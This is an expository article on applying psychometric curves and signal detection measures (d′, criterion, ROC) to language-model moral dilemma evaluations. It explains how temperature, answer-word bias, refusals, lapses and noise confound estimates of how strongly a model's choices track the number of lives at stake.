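# Separating value sensitivity from response bias with psychometric functions

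## What a value evaluation records, and why an unchanging answer is ambiguous

A value evaluation of a language model presents the model with choices, often moral dilemmas, and treats its answers as evidence of what it values. Many tests allow only two answers and report how often the model gave each. Psychometric functions come from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical quantities such as brightness or loudness. A psychophysicist varies one quantity in steps, counts how often an observer gives a certain response at each step, and fits a curve, the psychometric function, to the counts. In a value evaluation, the varied quantity can be a number of lives, a sum of money or a risk. The curve has several parameters that can vary independently, and researchers hope that different causes of an answer will affect different parameters.

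Suppose a hospital has one batch of a scarce medicine. One patient is due to receive it and will die without it, but it would save n other people. An evaluator asks a model, "Should the hospital divert the medicine? Answer yes or no," 100 times at each of five values of n: 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. About 90 of the 100 answers are "no" at every n.

The most obvious explanation for this record is that the model gives the number of lives no weight. Its value sensitivity, meaning how strongly its choices depend on a morally relevant quantity, would then be zero. At least six other explanations could account for the same record.

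- The model may have an inaction bias, a fixed leaning towards leaving things as they are. It could weigh the number and still answer "no", if the leaning outweighs even 10,000 lives.
- It may favour the word "no". Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found the opposite leaning in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Asked whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, it answered "Yes" even to a version that reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No".
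- Its answers may be lapses, that is, responses given independently of n.
- The range may stop too early. A model that would divert the medicine for a million people looks unmoved by any number up to 10,000.
- The model may misread the number, or respond to some other description of the stakes in the prompt.
- It may apply a moral rule that excludes the trade. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) records such a case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers, and cited an inviolable duty never to use a person as a mere means. Taken literally, that duty holds for any number of workers, though a single question about five cannot show whether the model would keep to it at 10,000.

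The explanation matters because a rule against sacrificing patients is a recognisable moral position, whereas a tendency to answer "no" provides hardly any information about the model's views on medicine.

### How an answer becomes a data point

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

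p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

The sampling temperature (T) alone can make a model's recorded answers constant. At T = 1, sampling follows the model's own probabilities. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds, so a "yes" with a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) drops to about 1.2% (1 to 81) if "yes" and "no" are the only candidates. At T = 0, the software always takes the most probable token. If a model's probability of "yes" climbs from 2% at n = 1 to 45% at n = 10,000, sampling at T = 1 would reveal the climb, but sampling at T = 0 would give "no" at every n.

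Repeating a question in the same wording averages out the randomness in sampling a model's answers. This makes the estimate for that wording more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a different wording. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) made 1.35 million independent calls to ten models at temperature 1. On the repeated rating questions, the answer was the same on every repeat for 40% of the combinations of dilemma and wording.

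A measured rate may also change from one week to the next. Himmelreich sent the same trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "Yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. An evaluator who tests small values of n one week and large values the next could mistake such drift for an effect of n, or miss a real effect because the drift cancelled it.

If a developer exposes token probabilities, an evaluator can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token instead of sampling answers. This works badly when the model is likely to start its reply with another word. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the token "I" an average probability of 0.95 at the start of its replies to harmful requests, as in "I cannot". If a medicine question triggered the same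 reaction, "yes" and "no" would share at most about 0.05 of the probability.

Someone then has to sort the replies. Himmelreich used four categories: Yes, No, Other (the model engages but gives no clear answer) and refusal. On the original trolley wording, 14% of GPT-4o's replies were "Yes" and 69% were refusals or had no clear answer. "Yes" and "No" were about equally common among the rest. When the prompt described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, the rate of "Yes" rose to 99–100%. A parser that counted everything other than "Yes" as "No" would have recorded the refusals and unclear answers on the original wording as opposition to pulling the lever. The 90% in the medicine example could reflect the same mistake.

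Automatic detection of refusals can misclassify answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too readily, estimates the probability of a refusal by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of phrases, including "No,". Including that phrase may be reasonable for requests for help, but in a yes/no dilemma it would count a verdict as a refusal. Huang flagged refusals and left them unscored. They made up 4.3% of the main trials, and most were on two veterinary dilemmas. Excluding refusals is harmless if they are equally common at every n. If questions about thousands of deaths trigger more of them, the replies that remain at large n are a different selection from those at small n.

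Free-text answers avoid the problem of fixed answer words but are harder to code. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) coded 31 trolley responses after the fact, with AI assistance, and marked one as borderline because it called diversion justifiable "from a utilitarian perspective" without making a choice. Huang had more success on a larger scale. Models stated a decision in their own words, and judge models from two families transcribed it. Both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 responses.

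### Yes/no questions and forced choices

The medicine question takes a yes or no answer about one proposed action. Huang points out that such an answer combines three separate things: the verdict on the proposal, the word itself, and the word's position in the instruction ("yes or no"). The medicine example adds a fourth, because answering "no" also leaves things as they are.

A forced-choice question lists both courses of action and asks for one of them, for example "A. Leave the medicine with the patient" or "B. Divert it to the n others". It replaces the words "yes" and "no" with letters and a printed order, which can introduce their own biases, so an evaluator has to swap them across trials. Inaction is still tied to one of the two outcomes, as it is in the yes/no format.

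Psychophysics uses the same two names, but some of its tasks have a correct answer that an observer can guess. In a forced-choice detection task, the observer says which of m displays contained a target, so someone who sees nothing will still be right 1/m of the time. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, explain that researchers usually fix the bottom of the curve at that value. The medicine question has no correct answer to guess, so there is no reason to fix the bottom at one half. It is more like the alignment task that Prins and Kingdom use as their example, in which an observer says whether the lower of two lines lies to the left or right of the upper one. The curve for that task gives the probability of a particular response rather than the probability of being correct.

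### The psychometric function

The usual form of the curve has four parameters:

P(act | x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

In the medicine example, "act" means diverting the medicine, and x is the base-10 logarithm of n, which ranges from 0 to 4. F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic function, F = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − α))).

Using the logarithm is a substantive assumption because it treats 10 people as halfway between 1 and 100. It also has a practical advantage. Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions*, a guide to curve-fitting software, explains for a related family of curves that two curves differing only in α are shifted copies of each other on a logarithmic axis, whereas on a linear axis their shapes differ as well.

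The crossing point α is the value of x at which F equals one half, so the two responses would be equally probable without lapses. The slope β sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. (*A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) instead uses β for the width of the rise, so sensitivity is 1/β.) The lapse terms γ and λ set the curve's lower and upper asymptotes. γ is the rate of acting that remains however small the number gets, and λ is the rate of not acting that remains however large it gets. Signal detection theory makes a related distinction between sensitivity, d′, and criterion, c.

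The table shows the probability of diverting the medicine under several settings, calculated from the formula with a logistic F.

| Setting | n = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: α = 2, β = 3, γ = λ = 0.02 | 2% | 7% | 50% | 93% | 98% |
| Baseline with α = 3 | 2% | 2% | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| Baseline with β = 1 | 13% | 28% | 50% | 72% | 87% |
| Baseline with γ = 0.20 | 20% | 24% | 59% | 94% | 98% |
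| Baseline with λ = 0.20 | 2% | 6% | 41% | 76% | 80% |
| Baseline with α = 6, γ = 0.10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| γ = 0.10, λ = 0.90, any α and β | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Raising α shifts the curve to the right, and lowering β makes it less steep without moving its midpoint. A larger γ raises the curve's lower limit, and a larger λ reduces its upper limit.

The last two rows both reproduce the medicine data. In the first, the model responds steeply to the number of lives and is evenly split at a million people, a hundred times the largest n in the test. In the second, the factor (1 − γ − λ) is zero and no answer depends on n. The data also fit a third description, in which there are no lapses and β shrinks towards zero while the product βα stays at 2.2, so F is about 10% everywhere. The model then has a constant leaning and gives no weight to the number, and there is no crossing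 point because α tends to infinity.

Testing a wider range of n would identify the model that changes its answer at a million, but it would not separate the other two, which predict 10% at every n. Similarly, a high rate of "no" at n = 10,000 does not by itself establish lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* reserves the term for errors at the asymptotes, since errors on the easiest cases tested can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range.

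### Scope insensitivity

Economists observed the flat response in people long before anyone tested a language model. They call it scope insensitivity, meaning that the value people state for a good hardly changes with the amount of the good. The classic demonstration is a survey in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), carried out with funding from Exxon after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The researchers asked about covers to keep migratory waterfowl out of waste-oil ponds, and told three separate groups that the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths.

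| Birds saved | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

A hundredfold increase in birds raised the mean by 10%, and no pair of groups differed significantly.

The standard objection is that the survey was a poor instrument. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that respondents filled in the questionnaire on their own in shopping malls. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who relied on the percentages saw three rather similar programmes. Carson found a significant upward trend after trimming the extreme answers, but conceded that even the trimmed values do not rise at every step. He also conceded that a reader who accepts a quick mall survey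 should count this one as evidence of insensitivity. The OECD still describes contingent valuation as a source of controversy.

Like each respondent in the bird survey, a model that receives every question in a fresh conversation sees only one number, which can affect its answers. In an early informal test, gpt-3.5-turbo suggested spending the same amount on a workplace problem whenever it affected more than a quarter of staff, but not when all the questions were in one chat. Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested this contrast more rigorously in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked models to rate how gains and losses between £0.20 and £12 would feel, and fitted a power function to the ratings, in which an exponent of 1 means that ratings grow in proportion to the money. For gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, the two models tested in every condition, the exponent was about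 0.16–0.20 when each amount came in a separate prompt and 0.87–0.98 when all the amounts came together. With these exponents, a sixtyfold increase in money roughly doubles the rating when the prompts are separate, but multiplies it by 35 or more when the amounts come together.

The compressed ratings did not carry over into choices either. Marks and Vollberg offered a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, again with one question per prompt. These two models and three others took the gamble on at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and on at most 10% of trials where it had the lower.

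## Signal detection: sensitivity and criterion

Fitting a psychometric function requires choice rates at several values of n, but signal detection theory can be applied with rates at only two. Those two rates are enough to estimate how well a model's answers distinguish the two values and, separately, how readily the model acts at either value. Psychologists have used the theory since the 1950s, at first mainly to study observers reporting whether a faint tone or light was present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) extends it to any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimulus apart.

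### Deriving d′ and c

Suppose we ask the medicine question at n = 10 and n = 1,000, and everything in a prompt that bears on the decision adds up to a single number, the evidence e for diverting the medicine. Even with n fixed, e varies because scenarios and wordings differ, and random sampling of the answer has much the same effect. Assume that e follows a normal distribution for each value of n, with the same spread but a higher mean when 1,000 people would benefit. The distributions overlap, so some questions about 10 people yield more evidence for diverting than some questions about 1,000. The model diverts the medicine whenever e exceeds a threshold.

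By convention, the class with the higher mean is the signal and the other class is the noise. The hit rate H is the rate of acting on signal questions, and the false-alarm rate FA is the rate of acting on noise questions. Now measure e in units of the common standard deviation and put zero halfway between the two means. If d′ is the distance between the means, they lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2. Let c be the position of the threshold on this scale. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point), the two rates are

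H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The inverse of Φ, written z, turns each rate back into a distance:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(FA) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one eliminates c, and adding them eliminates d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A positive c means the threshold lies above the midpoint, so the model is reluctant to act. The table applies the formulas to three imaginary models. For the accuracy column, we assume for now that diverting is right for 1,000 people and wrong for 10, and that the test has the same number of questions of each kind.

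| Model | H (n = 1,000) | FA (n = 10) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0.40 | 0.10 | 65% | 1.03 | +0.77 |
| Ready | 0.90 | 0.60 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |

For the reluctant model, z(0.40) = −0.25 and z(0.10) = −1.28. Their difference, the sensitivity, is 1.03, and minus half their sum, the criterion, is 0.77. All three models have the same accuracy, although the reluctant and ready models distinguish the two numbers better than the balanced one does. Both would reach 70% accuracy if their thresholds were at the midpoint.

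The formulas fail at rates of 0 and 1, where z is infinite. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of times the model acted and 1 to the number of trials. If a model always gives the same answer, the size of c then depends mostly on the number of trials. For example, if a model never diverts the medicine in 100 trials of each class, both corrected rates are 0.5/101 and c is 2.58. With 1,000 trials of each class, the same behaviour gives a c of 3.29. Unequal numbers of trials also affect d′. If an evaluator ran 1,000 trials at n = 1,000 but only 100 at n = 10, a model that never acts would get a d′ of −0.71.

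The medicine example opened with a record of 10% "yes" at every n. For any two of the tested values, this record gives d′ = 0 and c = 1.28, whichever explanation of it is true.

### What counts as a signal in a moral test

Most studies that apply the theory to language models rely on a correct answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, analysed refusals in 13 models. They treated an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal of it as a hit, so a low c means that a model refuses readily. They kept the requests fixed and changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in every model. The effect on d′ was smaller and less consistent.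 For example, d′ was 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. Spelling out the instructions more fully lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and left d′ at about 2.4. If a model refuses more unsafe requests after such a change, this is mostly because it has become more likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe.

Two limitations of the study are that three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and that the analysis counts clarifying questions, about a third of all responses, as failures to refuse.

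A dilemma has no label like "unsafe", but the evaluator can still define two classes by the quantity, treating questions with n = 1,000 as signal and questions with n = 10 as noise. A "hit" is then acting at the larger number, and a "false alarm" is acting at the smaller one. Diverting the medicine for 10 people counts as a false alarm but is not a mistake, so these rates don't measure accuracy.

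d′ is still a factual measure of whether the choices depend on the number of people who benefit. Someone who thinks that numbers should count will want it to be high, while someone who thinks that a hospital may never take medicine from a patient will want it to be zero. A negative d′ would mean that the model acts less often when more people benefit. That is hard to reconcile with either view, so it is a good reason to check how the model interpreted the question.

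A value of c = 0 also loses its usual meaning. In the refusal study, it means that a model misses unsafe requests as often as it refuses safe ones. In the medicine example, it means the threshold lies halfway between the evidence for 10 people and the evidence for 1,000, which are numbers the evaluator chose.

### From two values to a curve

How much this choice matters becomes clear once d′ and c are written in terms of a psychometric function. Suppose that the average evidence rises in a straight line with x, the base-10 logarithm of n, and that the noise is normal. The probability of acting is then

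P(act | x) = Φ(s(x − α))

This is a curve without lapses, with a cumulative normal in place of the logistic function. Its slope is s and its crossing point is α. Testing two values, x₁ and x₂, gives

d′ = s(x₂ − x₁)

c = s(α − (x₁ + x₂)/2)

So d′ is the slope times the distance between the two test values, and c is the slope times the distance from their midpoint to the crossing point. Dividing one by the other removes the slope:

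α = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (c/d′)(x₂ − x₁)

In the example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The reluctant model's crossing point is about 3.5, or 3,100 people, and the ready model's is about 0.5, or 3 people. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) fitted crossing points to models' decisions about using tools, and these points followed c/d′ almost exactly (r = 0.999).

Because c depends on the test values, it is a poor summary of a moral leaning. Consider a model with s = 1 that is evenly split at 100 people. When tested with 10 and 1,000 people, it has d′ = 2 and c = 0. When tested with 1,000 and 100,000, it has the same d′ but c = −2, which suggests a strong bias toward acting, even though its crossing point is still 100 people. The value of c also depends on the slope, so a noisier model with the same crossing point gets a c closer to zero and appears less biased.

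Lapses, which are answers that ignore n, also can't be detected from only two values of n. If 10% of answers at each end of the curve are lapses, a true d′ of 4 is measured as about 2.4, the same as for a less sensitive model with no lapses. Separating lapses from low sensitivity requires more values of n, including some where the curve has levelled off.

### ROC curves and unequal variance

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against FA as the threshold moves and the distributions stay fixed. A very strict threshold puts the model near (0, 0), where it never acts, and a very lax one near (1, 1). The reluctant and ready models lie on the same ROC curve, and the balanced model lies on a lower one. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen signal question yields more evidence than a randomly chosen noise question. It is 0.5 for a model that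 cannot distinguish the classes and 0.77 for a d′ of 1.03. Computing the AUC requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

Plotting z(H) against z(FA) instead turns the curve into a straight line, the z-ROC, if the distributions are normal. With equal spreads, the line has a slope of 1 and lies d′ above the diagonal. With unequal spreads, its slope is r, the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal. (It has nothing to do with the slope of a psychometric function.)

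Unequal spreads undermine the simple d′. Suppose that the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the signal has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2. A threshold at 0 gives H = 0.77 and FA = 0.50, so d′ = 0.75. Moving the threshold to 2 gives H = 0.40 and FA = 0.02, so d′ = 1.75. The distributions are the same, and a change of criterion alone has more than doubled the apparent sensitivity. A corrected measure takes r into account:

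dₐ = √(2/(1 + r²)) × [z(H) − r z(FA)]

It is 0.95 at both thresholds. But estimating r requires several points on the ROC curve. Researchers get these points by collecting confidence ratings, changing the rewards for each answer or, with language models, using token probabilities.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted this fuller model to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, the noise was a wrong one, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer. The slope of the z-ROC was below 1 in all 42 conditions, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory. The evidence therefore varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. (The paper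 prints the formula for dₐ with the ratio on z(H), which is correct only if the ratio is inverted.) Equal spreads can't be assumed for moral questions either, because the signal will again have the wider spread if questions about thousands of people differ more in how believable they are than questions about ten.

Paying people more for hits, or less for false alarms, moves their criterion and should leave their sensitivity unchanged. Cacioli's main hypothesis was that temperature would do the same in language models, because it leaves their underlying scores unchanged. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the criterion moved as expected, but the hypothesis failed because AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, since the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 on the trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes which answer the model writes,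 so the thing to be judged changes along with the supposed criterion, whereas in a perception experiment the light stays the same whatever the observer's criterion.

The absolute values of dₐ in this study deserve little weight because the log-probability of an answer reflects how naturally it is phrased as well as whether it is correct. When Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of correct answers with those of the models' own wrong answers, dₐ was near zero in most conditions, but it was 1.7 to 3.4 when the wrong answers were chosen at random.

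A dilemma with two fixed answers is a simpler case, provided that the model answers with a single token and writes no reasoning first. If the log-odds of acting are β(x − α) at a temperature of 1, they are (β/T)(x − α) at temperature T, so a higher temperature lowers the slope without moving the crossing point. Doubling the temperature changes the ready model's rates from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.75 and 0.55. Its d′ drops from 1.03 to 0.55, and its c moves from −0.77 to −0.40. Two evaluators who sample the same model at different temperatures will therefore get different values of d′ and c but the same crossing point.

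### Can the criterion move on its own?

A fairer test of the theory keeps the material fixed and changes something that should affect only the criterion. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran such a test on six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. (Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant.) The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The prompt stated that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which gives a reason to favour one answer but no information about any single text. Laubrock used the log-odds of the two answer words as the measure of evidence and computed d′ from the AUC.

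In all but 14 of the 72 comparisons, a model gave the same answer to nearly every text under at least one of the two prompts. In those 14, changing the stated share reliably shifted the criterion every time but d′ only 3 times, and the average change in d′ was 0.10. This is decent support for treating the two measures as separate, although d′ changed reliably in 28 of the full 72 comparisons, in no consistent direction.

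A pure change of criterion adds the same amount to the log-odds of every text. The base models came close to this, but the post-trained models often shifted some texts much more than others. Moving the stated share from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of an ideal observer who believes the statement. The base models shifted by 6–51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models overreacted, shifting by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.

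Instructions to be cautious are even less dependable. In Cacioli's study, a conservative system prompt hardly moved the criterion and lowered dₐ by 0.11 to 0.25, the opposite of what Gupta and Tanwisuth found for refusals. The tasks and models differ, so the results need not conflict. But an evaluator who tells a model to "avoid rash decisions" in a dilemma cannot assume that only the criterion will change.

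### Evidence that does not reach the answer

Saturated answers can hide substantial sensitivity. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The model answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, though half of the conclusions did not follow, so d′ computed from its answers is zero. Yet the log-odds of "YES" over "NO" were mostly higher for the valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. The log-odds never fell below zero, the point at which the answer would switch, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Moving the threshold by an amount fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

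An evaluator who samples at temperature 0 and gets "no" at every n should therefore check the log-odds before concluding that the number has no effect. The log-odds may also be flat. On a task about following long paths through a grid, the same model again always answered "YES", and the AUC of its log-odds was only 0.54.

Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. In the grid task, the probe recovered hardly more than the log-odds did, which suggests that the model had not computed the answer at all. Laubrock's probes, by contrast, separated human from AI texts with a median d′ across models of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ values for the models' own answers were mostly near zero, and some were well below it. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B, for example,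 had a d′ of −0.81 on the chat messages, meaning that it tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones.

A bias cannot produce a negative d′, because it adds the same amount to every text's score and leaves their order unchanged. This failure therefore differs in kind from the misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues describe. The models were not necessarily reversing a correct internal verdict, since Laubrock also applied a probe trained on the newspaper passages to the chat messages, and it got their order wrong too. A model that uses one fixed idea of what AI writing looks like could do well on newspapers and badly on chats.

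Post-training changed how well the models' answers reflected this information, and the direction depended on the task. For authorship, d′ fell by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. For the truth of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", d′ rose sharply in the models that had judged them poorly. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the base models' own answers had a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, raised d′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could register.

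Laubrock then manipulated the training directly by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. On the newspaper passages, d′ was 2.18 with the added texts and −0.06 without them. On the chat messages, d′ was −0.58 after the same training, although a probe could still identify their authorship about as well as before.

A model can thus represent a property and not use it. In value evaluations, n is printed in the prompt, so a probe can almost certainly recover it. Even simple word counts separated Laubrock's texts as well as the probes did. Recovering "1,000" from the activations does not show that the model represents what the number stands for or uses it to choose. A more useful probe would target something the model has to work out, such as which of two options saves more people when the prompt describes them in different terms. If that probe succeeds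 while the log-odds stay flat, the model probably did not misread the question. It may still be following a moral rule that excludes the trade, or failing to use the information.

### A shift in the evidence looks like a bias

Researchers often read a change in c as a change in how someone responds, and a change in d′ as a change in what they perceive. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, show that the inference about c is invalid. Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which outward-pointing tails at the ends of a line make it look longer and inward-pointing tails make it look shorter. They simulated observers who classified 5 cm and 7 cm lines as short or long. Perceived length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observers answered "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm.

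The outward tails made both lines look longer, which moved the midpoint between the two distributions to about 6.8 cm. The inward tails moved it to about 5.2 cm. By the formulas above, c is then about −0.67 for the outward tails and +0.67 for the inward tails, although the observers' rule never changed. (Witt and colleagues define c as the sum of z(H) and z(FA), so their values have the opposite sign and are twice as large.) The simulated d′ did not differ between the two kinds of tail. When Witt and colleagues instead simulated a change in the response rule, they got similar values of d′ and c.

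The zero point of c is the midpoint between the two distributions, so c measures only the threshold's distance from that midpoint. Raising the threshold by one unit produces the same H and FA as lowering both distributions by one unit.

The objection is more serious in a moral test, because the evidence includes whatever the model values. Suppose the ready model is told that the patient who would lose the medicine is six years old, and its rates of diverting fall from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.40 and 0.10. It now behaves exactly like the reluctant model. Its d′ is still 1.03, but its c has gone from −0.77 to +0.77 and its crossing point has risen about a thousandfold. The model may have become more hesitant to act when a child is involved, or it may just as well be giving a child's life more weight. If so, the shift would reflect a moral judgement, and it would be wrong to call that weighting "response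 bias".

If evidence grows with the logarithm of n, the value a model places on the n others also shifts the criterion, c. A model that counts each of them half as much, say because they live abroad, will respond as if n had been halved. On a logarithmic scale, this moves both distributions down by the same distance, which changes c but leaves d′ the same. So c can include the value the model places on a life, while d′ reflects only how strongly its choices change as the number grows. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to report d′ as "how much the model values lives" and c as "inaction bias".

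Witt and colleagues allow one exception, when a manipulation shifts only the signal distribution, as in experiments where the noise trials contain no stimulus. The shift then appears in d′, and a change in c can be attributed to the decision rule. The nearest moral equivalent would be a question with n = 0, where diverting the medicine helps nobody, so the value of the others cannot affect the answer. But most models would presumably never divert the medicine in that case, and c and d′ would again depend largely on the number of trials. The value of the patient would also still shift both distributions.

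More trials of the same question will not resolve the ambiguity, because the two explanations predict the same rates. For perception, Witt and colleagues recommend designs that leave less room for response bias, indirect measures such as people's actions, and brain imaging. For a model, the closest equivalents are changes to the question that separate the possible explanations for the shift. Swapping the answer words shows whether the shift follows a word. Rewriting the dilemma so that the child loses the medicine unless the hospital acts reveals more about the weight given to the child. A model that gives the child more weight should now act more often, whereas one that has merely become hesitant should act less often.

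Laubrock intervened on activations by copying internal states from one version of a model into another at chosen layers and prompt positions. From the middle of the network onwards, the states at positions after the text carried the effect of post-training on authorship judgments, while the text's own states did not. In earlier layers, the text's own states contributed in one of the two models tested. An evaluator could copy states in the same way between a prompt about a child and one about an adult to see whether the shift arises where the model processes the patient's description or where it forms its answer. A shift that arises late could still be a valuation, since a model may weigh the child's life only after reading the question.

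## The slope: how strongly choices follow a morally relevant quantity

A shallow slope, like a low d′, means that a model's choices follow the number of lives only weakly. The model may care little about lives, or it may care a great deal and answer erratically. A simple model of the choice shows why the slope cannot separate the two. Suppose that the language model acts when the benefit of acting, plus some random disturbance, outweighs the cost:

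P(act) = σ((w·g(n) − C + k) / s)

σ is the logistic function, as before. The weight w is how much the quantity counts in the model's decision. The coding g sets whether the number n enters the decision linearly, as its logarithm, or as a power of n. C is the competing cost, such as the death of the patient who loses the medicine. The fixed leaning k favours acting if positive and not acting if negative, and s is the amount of noise. The formula leaves out lapses.

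### Weight and noise

If g(n) is the base-10 logarithm of n, this is the logistic curve from the medicine example, with

β = w/s

α = (C − k)/w

Doubling w, C, k and s together changes none of the probabilities. A slope of 0.4 could come from w = 0.4 and s = 1, or from w = 4 and s = 10, and more trials of the same kind could not distinguish the two. Economists have long had the same problem with models of consumer choice. Helveston (2022) explains in *logitr* that infinitely many combinations of weights and noise produce the same choice probabilities, so the usual practice is to divide everything by the noise. The resulting coefficients are relative to the noise and have no units.

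As in signal detection theory, the noise includes differences between scenarios and wordings as well as random sampling. Hess and Train (2017) point out that when people's choices depend heavily on factors outside the fitted model, the coefficients for the factors inside it are smaller. So even a language model sampled at temperature 0 can have a shallow slope when an evaluator averages over many scenarios.

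The noise may not be a fixed property of a model, because it may also depend on the weight. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* analyses an idealised agent that must spend resources to get information before deciding. It predicts a steeper curve when the payoffs are scaled up, because finer discrimination is then worth more of those resources. If reasoning models put more effort into questions that matter more to them, a larger w would also lower s. This is speculative, since the result is theoretical and concerns an ideal agent.

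### Adding a second quantity

An evaluator can get around this problem by varying a second quantity in the same choices. Suppose diverting the medicine also costs the hospital m million pounds, and the evaluator varies n and m independently. Each model then has two slopes, one per tenfold increase in the number of people and one per million pounds. The table gives the probability of diverting the medicine to 1,000 people, with no constant term for simplicity.

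| Model | Slope for lives | Slope for money | m = 1 | m = 6 | m = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 69% | 23% | 4% |

B's slope for lives is half as large as A's, but so is its slope for money. For both models, a tenfold increase in the number of people offsets £2 million, and both are evenly split at £6 million when 1,000 people would benefit, so they make the same trade-off and differ only in noise. If the models answer with a single token, B could be A sampled at twice the temperature. C has the same slope for lives as B but gives lives half as much weight relative to money, since a tenfold increase in people offsets only £1 million.

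These choices alone provide no unit for measuring how much B cares, so I doubt that it means anything to say B might care half as much about everything. The ratio has a weaker version of this problem, because C may give less weight to lives than A does, or more weight to money. A third quantity, such as hours of staff time, would help to show which of the two weights is unusual.

Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, stresses that two fitted models can imply the same willingness to pay and still predict different choices. A and B have equal trade-offs, but B approves the £11 million diversion 27% of the time and A only 12%, a difference that would matter to a hospital using either.

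Hess also uses the effect of income on travel choices to show how to tell a change in noise from a change in values. If income alters only a traveller's sensitivity to cost, the price they would pay to save an hour changes. If it multiplies their sensitivity to time and cost by the same factor, that price stays the same. An evaluator can apply the same test to a new system prompt. If the prompt halves both slopes, it has made the answers noisier. If it halves only the slope for lives, it has changed the trade-off.

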